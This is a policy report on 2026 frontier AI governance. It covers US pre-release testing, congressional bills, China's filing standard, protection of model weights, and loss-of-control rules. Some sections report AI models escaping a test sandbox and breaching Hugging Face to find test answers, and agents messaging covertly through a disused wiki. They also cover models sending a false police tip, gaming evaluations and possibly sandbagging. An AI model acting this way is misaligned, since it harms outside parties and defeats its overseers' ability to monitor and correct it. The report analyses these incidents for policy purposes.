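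Critics on the right agree with much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it, and by 26 June said the prediction had come true. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will not learn the criteria, the companies covered or the reasons for any decision.

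The legal reply is that the order creates no licence and could not have created one. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that a mandatory permit would need a statute and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one without it. This is a good reading of the order, but it does not cover Fable 5, which the government got withdrawn by using export controls. The government lifted those controls within three weeks, which is faster than most lawsuits, so a company that eventually won in court would still have missed its launch.

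There is also the practical reply that the government behaved reasonably. Fable 5 had a real security flaw, the restrictions ended once Anthropic fixed it, and GPT-5.6 reached the public after 12 days. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Other critics think the scheme is too weak. Third Way, a centrist think tank, says in *Check Before Launch* that laboratories can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable, systematic assessment. It wants vetting to be mandatory and models that fail to be barred from public release.

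Calling this arrangement "licensing" is slightly misleading. A licence applicant normally knows what to submit, who will decide and how to appeal, but American developers have none of these assurances. For a company that the government singles out, the arrangement is arguably worse than a licence. It is much lighter for everyone else, since a developer whose model raises no concerns can launch without asking. Two cases in a single month are weak evidence of a permanent system, but they show that the government can delay a frontier model when it wants to, whatever the order says about licences.

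### Can companies share models with other governments?

It is unclear whether an American company that takes part in the framework may still give an unreleased model to AISI or another foreign body. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. The question was still open in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

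The order does not explicitly forbid such sharing, but it could easily hinder it. The US government has the model for 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, so a company that gave AISI a copy during that period might be breaking that sequence. The framework's nondisclosure terms could also restrict what a company may tell foreign officials about American findings. And the June directive treated foreigners' use of Fable 5 as subject to Commerce Department control. A cautious company would probably ask the US government before sharing with AISI.

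This matters a great deal for Britain because AISI needs early access to influence a model before release. If it had to wait until launch, it could still publish useful results, but the developer would already have customers and less reason to make changes. The EU is less exposed because its Code of Practice relies mainly on a report the company writes. But the company could not include the NSA's classified results in that report, so European officials might judge a model without some of the best evidence about it.

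### Who could block a release under the bills in Congress?

Three proposals, none of which is law, would replace this improvised arrangement with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

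| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a release | On what finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards to define this |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, by withholding approval | None needed, since a model cannot launch until the government approves it |
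| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet government safety standards |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a true licensing system. If the regulator were slow or short of staff, the model's release would be delayed. Under the other two, the government has to act to stop a release, so a slow regulator benefits the developer. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would at least do so in public and with the consent of Congress.

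The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that this version took its core from the Great American AI Act, the longer discussion draft. The first version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

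The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. It would give the Commerce Secretary "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without the standards and inside evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision. This would be similar to the summer of 2026, except that Congress would have authorised the Secretary's power.

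It is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Hashim and colleagues welcome all three proposals but acknowledge that having one Republican backer does not mean the bill will pass.

Any power to block a model's release needs limits. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Disclosure and a right of appeal would address most of the complaints about what happened in June and still let the government act quickly.

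### What can a 30-day test miss?

The NSA's benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI tests for a wider range of national security risks, but under the order its results do not determine which models are covered.

Thirty days is also short compared with the time attackers have. The government moved against Fable 5 three days after its public release. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, so any testers who examined the model before launch either missed the jailbreak or did not consider it a reason to wait. They were not necessarily incompetent, since the public will try far more things in an afternoon than a team of testers can in a month.

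The results also depend on which version officials test. Testing a model with reduced safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past them, but gives little evidence of how hard that would be. Fable 5's problem was in the safeguards. Officials have to test the model with both reduced and full safeguards to catch both kinds of weakness, and the order gives them no extra time for the second test.

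A test result also goes out of date, because companies update their models after release, and customers connect them to new tools or pay for more computation per answer.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic noted a tendency toward this "evaluation awareness" in its internal audit of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. Test scenarios tend to be tidier than real work, and a model can notice this. It might then behave better than it would with a real customer, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task. Keeping the benchmark classified stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still tell that an unfamiliar task is a test.

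Testers can check whether a poor score understates a model's ability by giving the model extra training on hacking tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. Finding out how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching is probably harder, because testers have no equally direct method and a longer review would not provide one. Watching the model at work inside the company might help, because those tasks are real. The SAFE AI Act draft would allow something close to this, since its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies' own staff could use them.

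## How does China's approval before launch work?

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public in China must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and assess it against published pass marks. These mostly concern the content of the chatbot's training data and answers, and none measures whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Neither the US nor the EU has published pass marks, and American developers can launch a model without permission unless the government intervenes.

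### From application to filing number

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central government bodies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that only researches a model or uses it internally, or to a service offered only abroad.

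Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase, but it easily fits a chatbot that can discuss the news with millions of people. Algorithm filing began in 2022 with recommendation feeds, such as those in short-video apps. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), the government extended it in 2023 to AI-made text, voices and images, and to the companies that supply the technology.

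The company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. The Measures set no deadline and do not specify how local and national officials divide the review. Article 19 lets officials demand an explanation of a model's training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

In practice, the filing works much like a permit, although Article 17 does not state that a company must wait for approval. Live services must display the name and filing number of the model they use, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), so a company needs the number before its live service can comply.

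Applications that only call a model someone else has filed can use a lighter process called registration. For example, a small company that builds a homework helper on a filed model only has to register the helper with the local office.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported that Beijing had 325 of the filed services by late October. Foreign brands can also complete filing. Apple Intelligence did so for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

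The CAC's notice counts only successful filings, so it gives no idea of how often officials turn a service down.

### The test in numbers

The security assessment follows a technical standard. The first version, TC260-003, was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some companies helped write the standard used to assess them.

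The assessment starts with the training data. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use it. The company then filters all the remaining data and samples the result.

Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions that together cover 31 listed risks, and it must update them at least monthly. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse. Testers draw random samples from each of the three sets. The table applies the current pass marks to a hypothetical text chatbot.

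| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Hypothetical chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 3,880 acceptable (97%) | Pass |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable | 98.5% acceptable | Pass |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks | 930 acceptable (93%) | Pass |
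| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks | 915 acceptable (91.5%) | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | Refuses 288 (96%) | Pass |
| Questions it should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% | Refuses 21 (7%) | Fail |

This chatbot is too cautious. To pass, it has to answer at least six more of the questions it should not refuse. But if the company makes it more willing to answer in general, it will fail if it also answers more than three additional questions it should refuse. Together, the two refusal tests stop a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

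Under the 2024 version, failing an item did not necessarily end an application. The company could explain the failure, describe its plan to fix it and report that it had "partially" met the requirements. The 2025 standard is looser in one respect, because its main text includes only the 90% mark for answers and the 5% limit on data sources. The other marks in the table are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Officials may still expect companies to meet them, since the standard exists to support filing.

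A model can pass the test while failing every question about one risk, because the pass marks apply to the average across all risks. The smallest permitted bank has 2,000 questions, of which as few as 50 could be about terrorism and extremism. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 would still score about 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. It could also answer all 20 terrorism questions in a refusal bank of 500 and still refuse 96% of the bank.

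The company also has a lot of control over the result. The 2024 version let it do the assessment itself, as long as the people responsible for the company, for safety and for legal compliance signed the report. Under the current standard, a company may use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and it does not have to write new ones for the final assessment. A high score may therefore partly reflect practice on the same questions.

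### Political content and safety

The 31 risks fall into five groups, and the standard demands much more testing for some than for others.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum "should refuse" questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 20 |
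| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, loss of privacy, defamation | 20 | None |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong medical information | 20 | None |

Three of the risks are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, endangering national security or the national image, and inciting separatism. Officials could also interpret two others, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, as political. Most of the rest, such as terrorism, discrimination and invasion of privacy, would be familiar to content moderators in Europe or America.

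Political content still gets more attention than a simple count suggests. Companies need at least 200 filter keywords for each risk in the "socialist core values" group and 100 for each type of discrimination, but none for harm to someone's health. The bank of questions that the model should not refuse also has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot therefore has to answer some political questions, and in a way that is acceptable to the state.

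### Does anyone test for cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks?

The filing test does not require companies to check whether their AI could deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The 2024 version warned companies about these risks but set no questions or pass mark for them, and the 2025 standard dropped the warning. A recipe for a nerve agent would presumably count as prohibited content, but no company has to test for one specifically.

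The current standard requires companies to look for hidden backdoors in their models, check their code for vulnerabilities and monitor for attacks. These measures protect the model from hackers but do not show whether hackers could use it against someone else.

Chinese officials and their advisers discuss the larger risks elsewhere. In September 2025, TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework proposed keeping sensitive material in these fields out of training data. It also discussed humans losing control of advanced AI.

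A year later, TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), drawn up under the CAC's guidance. Its foreword warns of automated, large-scale cyberattacks and of AI that increasingly improves itself, perhaps faster than people can predict or control. One of its five principles includes "preventing loss of control", and an appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. These frameworks are guidance, and a company can complete its filing without showing that it has followed them.

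There is little agreement on how urgent the problem is. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control of AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had raised concerns about loss of control and about AI combined with biology.

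GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* overstates how far the two countries agree when it calls testing before deployment their strongest point of agreement. Its Chinese example is a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, which requires tests for extreme risks before release. The framework is a research laboratory's policy, and the CAC does not make it a condition of filing.

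### What changed in 2026

An amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January, mentions AI directly for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. These general commitments did not add a new test for chatbots.

China still has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said on 3 November that it wanted to speed up work on one. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the briefing, promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and said developers should disclose risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision.

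Standards for the whole life cycle could close a gap, because the current assessment concentrates on training data and the finished service, and the Measures exempt models that a company uses only internally. But Wang gave no date for the law and no thresholds or tests for the standards. The agency was describing its plans for the five years to 2030.

Two weeks later, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay that went further on the risks. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion" and could even threaten human survival. The essay is mainly about international governance, and also criticizes export controls and the exclusion of poorer countries. Its publication in Qiushi is good evidence that such fears are now respectable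 in the Party, but weaker evidence that the CAC will start testing for these risks.

### Censorship, or the only working approval system?

Critics can reasonably call the regime censorship presented as safety regulation. Article 4 of the Measures tells providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the list of risks in a draft of the standard largely matched China's existing rules for online content, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A service needs a filing if it might influence public opinion, however weak its model is, while a far more capable model that stays inside a laboratory needs none. This suggests that preventing catastrophe is not the government's main concern.

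There are good reasons to take the system seriously. More than a thousand services have gone through it, while the US government has held back two models by improvised means. Companies know the pass marks in advance and must reassess a service after an important update. Many of the requirements also give users ordinary protections. For example, companies must let users opt out of having their conversations used as training data, and the option should be no more than four clicks away. Filings have also grown quickly, so the process has not stopped Chinese companies from launching products.

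A long list of filings shows that companies can get through the process, but not that the process makes their products safer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both versions of the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

The CAC's tests are better described as censorship, but the approval system could in principle include other tests. TC260 could add questions about pathogens to the standard without a new law. Hacking ability would be harder to test, because testers would have to watch a model attack realistic computer systems instead of reading its answers to a list of questions. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, too many to test every model this way. It would first need a way to pick out the most dangerous models,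 and the filing rules contain no threshold for computation or capability. Framework 3.0's appendix on grading AI risks might eventually provide one.

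## How well must model weights be protected from theft?

A government can delay a model or have it withdrawn only while the developer controls who runs it. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and nobody can recall the copy. Most rules on preventing theft are vague. The EU's rules are the most specific, but they still largely let the developer decide whether to prepare for an attack by a foreign state.

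### Why thieves would want the weights

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture (its basic design), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

RAND concentrates on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the design. An engineer can memorize a design, and many colleagues need to know it. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most staff don't need to be able to copy them. Even so, RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing cases involving Meta and Mistral.

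Criminals, employees and foreign states might all try to steal model weights. RAND lists 38 methods they could use, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, planting job candidates and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about what criminals can do and about the serious risk from insiders. They disagreed much more about what states can do, because states' best operations rarely become public.

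### Theft and distillation

A rival can also get some of a model's abilities by distillation, without stealing its weights. It sends the model many questions through the ordinary paid service, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Unlike a thief, who gets an exact copy, the rival has to pay for training and may end up with a worse model.

Protecting the weights from theft does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers that the developer's model gives. A developer can look for suspicious patterns of questions and limit how many each account may ask, but a determined rival can open more accounts. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to UK Gov Secure AI infrastructure CFI* concedes that developers cannot fully prevent extraction through a public interface. The consortium promotes a competing kind of protection, but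 the point is hard to dispute because customers have to receive answers.

The law also treats weight theft and distillation differently. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they prevent unauthorised "modification or transfer" of unreleased weights. That wording does not obviously cover distillation, which transfers no weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are the usual benchmark for how well weights are protected. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

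| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; a log of who accessed sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; encryption keys in a management system; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; several people must approve sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
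| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while in use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack method was for each type of attacker. RAND then generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it counters.

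The levels are rough guides, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

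### What the rules require

None of the main rules sets a RAND level as its minimum. The levels in this table are estimates based on the attackers and measures each rule mentions.

| Rule | Legal force | Closest level | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | About SL3 | Whether to plan for state attackers; substitutes for listed measures |
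| California SB 53 | Binding on large developers | None | Which protections to adopt |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | SL1 or SL2 | What counts as "proportionate" |
| US draft guidance on AI data centres | Voluntary | None | Whether to follow it |

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers the company intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. The company must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, run background checks on people who could access them, and review access permissions at least every six months. It may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose. The Code also mentions encrypting weights while they are in use, an SL4 measure, but only "as appropriate".

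A company does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief could download the better model instead. But it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that is worse overall but better at, for example, hacking.

SB 53 requires much less because it lets developers choose their own protections. It also requires them to report fewer thefts. Under the Code, a company normally has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious breach in which someone takes its weights. The California statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a developer to report such a theft only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have to tell California that a foreign intelligence agency had copied its model if nobody was hurt.

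The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers AI systems in general, so it sets only a baseline. Under the code, developers should have proportionate protection for confidential weights, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). The government intended the code as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* identifies this standard as TS 104 223. A shared baseline is useful for the many companies that neglect ordinary security, but "proportionate" gives a frontier developer little guidance on whether to prepare for criminals or spies.

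US agencies are still drafting their guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a first draft published in July 2026 for NIST and CAISI, covers threats to the computers, networks and storage in AI data centres and is meant as groundwork for later guidelines. It leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to a separate project, although many of RAND's 38 attack methods exploit them. Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems. It notes that current data centre standards rarely do enough about signals leaking from electronic equipment, except at classified sites.

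### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to protect their weights, but it is meant to reduce the number of software flaws that thieves and other attackers can exploit. Section 2(d), as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that choose to join. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.

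The order lists the clearinghouse's tasks but not a procedure for sending it reports. An AI company might, for example, use its model to find a flaw in software that banks use and send the details to the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would check that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and coordinate a fix with the software's maker, and the banks would then receive the patch. The clearinghouse would also coordinate who scans which software, so that companies do not waste time scanning the same program. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a somewhat wider role, in which the clearinghouse centralises information on AI-related threats as well as vulnerabilities.

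*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to get involved early so that they can shape how the order works. The order doesn't settle what the NSA may do with what it learns, and it does not forbid the agency from exploiting a flaw before the maker fixes it. A central list of unpatched flaws would also be very attractive to foreign spies.

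The clearinghouse could be most useful in getting patches to the people who need them. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, a password manager, that began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, so finding more flaws would not have helped. But the clearinghouse can't force a private company to install an update, and it would protect model weights only indirectly, because AI companies rely on much of the same software as everyone else.

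### What developers disclose

The 2023 White House pledges included one to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 signatories had published about keeping their promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of which concerned weights: whether the company had cybersecurity practices to protect them, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. A company scored a point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised.

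Companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% on weight security. Eleven scored zero on weight security: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

These scores measure disclosure, not security. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about how it did so would score zero, and it might have good reasons to keep quiet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that the pledge fits some companies badly because they develop few models. But they argue that most companies could say more without helping attackers. Confirming that an insider-threat programme exists seems unlikely to help a thief. The low scores mean that the public could not tell whether most companies had kept this promise, which is a serious weakness in a pledge that nobody else was checking.

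The study covers documents up to the end of 2024. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to make some disclosures. Anthropic has published a paper on confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a model's memory even from the operating system of the machine it runs on. The paper explains a design and is not evidence that the company's models run this way.

Neither kind of document gives outsiders a RAND level they can verify. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker added that nobody states this publicly, so it is an informed guess.

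### Is protection from states realistic?

A common objection is that no company can protect its weights from a determined state and still keep up with its competitors. RAND partly agreed in 2024, concluding that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Even SL4 requires companies to sacrifice significant productivity and convenience.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. This first draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to have the option of adopting SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months, but does not ask them to adopt it now. Companies therefore need to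 start early on whatever takes years, such as secure buildings and changes to chips.

The draft applies the strictest rules to a small area to preserve speed. The weights stay in "enclaves" that run only approved code, inside a larger network with no outside connections. Researchers can work in the larger network, including from other secure offices, and AI models can run experiments there. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defence still can't get the weights out quickly.

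Limiting the rate of outgoing data suits internal research better than a public chatbot. Suppose a model has 2 terabytes of weights and sends each user 200 bytes of text per second. Serving 100 researchers at once takes 20 kilobytes per second, and at that rate a thief would need more than three years to extract the weights. Serving 10,000 customers at once takes 2 megabytes per second, enough to extract them in under 12 days. Compressing the weights would shorten both times. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

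Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Training one model across several sites may become impractical if staff have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and private companies may be unable to vet staff as thoroughly as governments do. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has tampered with. No company has shown that the draft plan works at full scale.

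The objection is therefore right today, and probably will be for some time for models that serve millions of customers, but it is a much weaker reason to stop at SL2 or SL3. By RAND's definitions, leading state hackers can mount a standard operation more than 100 times a year, but even the most capable states give top priority to only a handful of operations. A developer at SL4 would force a state to use one of these top-priority operations to steal its model. If the FAR.AI speaker's estimate is right, most developers could make theft much harder before they reach the unsolved problems of SL5.

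## What do the rules say about keeping AI under human control?

A developer can lose control of a model even if nobody steals its weights. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems without anyone telling them to. The EU and California already had rules on loss of control, but their drafters seem to have had larger disasters in mind, and the rules fit these incidents badly.

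### Loss of control in the legal texts

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, which the Code describes as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" it. A developer has to consider, for example, whether its model might deceive people, copy itself or resist changes to its goals. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of "the entire model lifecycle", so one round of tests before launch is not enough.

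California's SB 53 counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk, but only if the harm could reach the law's mass-casualty or billion-dollar threshold. The same threshold applies to a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight". A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, but the law doesn't require the developer to keep a person in charge or build an off switch.

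Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to what most people would mean by human control. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to let a recruiter reject the ranking. But the AI Omnibus postponed this article, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027 or August 2028. Even without the delay, it probably would not have applied to the 2026 incidents, because it covers systems sold for particular sensitive uses and the incidents mostly involved models in tests.

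### What happened in 2026

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, doing much of this within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Inside OpenAI, they also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days.

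OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. The company disclosed the break-in in late July and published a technical report on 26 August, which also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A rule that only required monitoring would not have been enough here, because people decided not to stop the test after the alert.

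In a separate case, OpenAI agents spent two months passing messages to one another through about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 hacking tests on 23 July and found six bad runs in three separate incidents, the earliest in April. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, describes "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case. If the figures are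 right, the six bad runs amount to about one in 23,500 tests, a rare failure that a developer running hundreds of thousands of tests should still expect to recur.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

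### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

Leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September, after most of these incidents had become public. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
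2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense. But a company that breaks the agreement faces no penalty. Duball reports that Trump praised the industry's "self-policing" and said it was "very hard" for someone to come in and examine such complex models, even though the agreement relies on outside auditors. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

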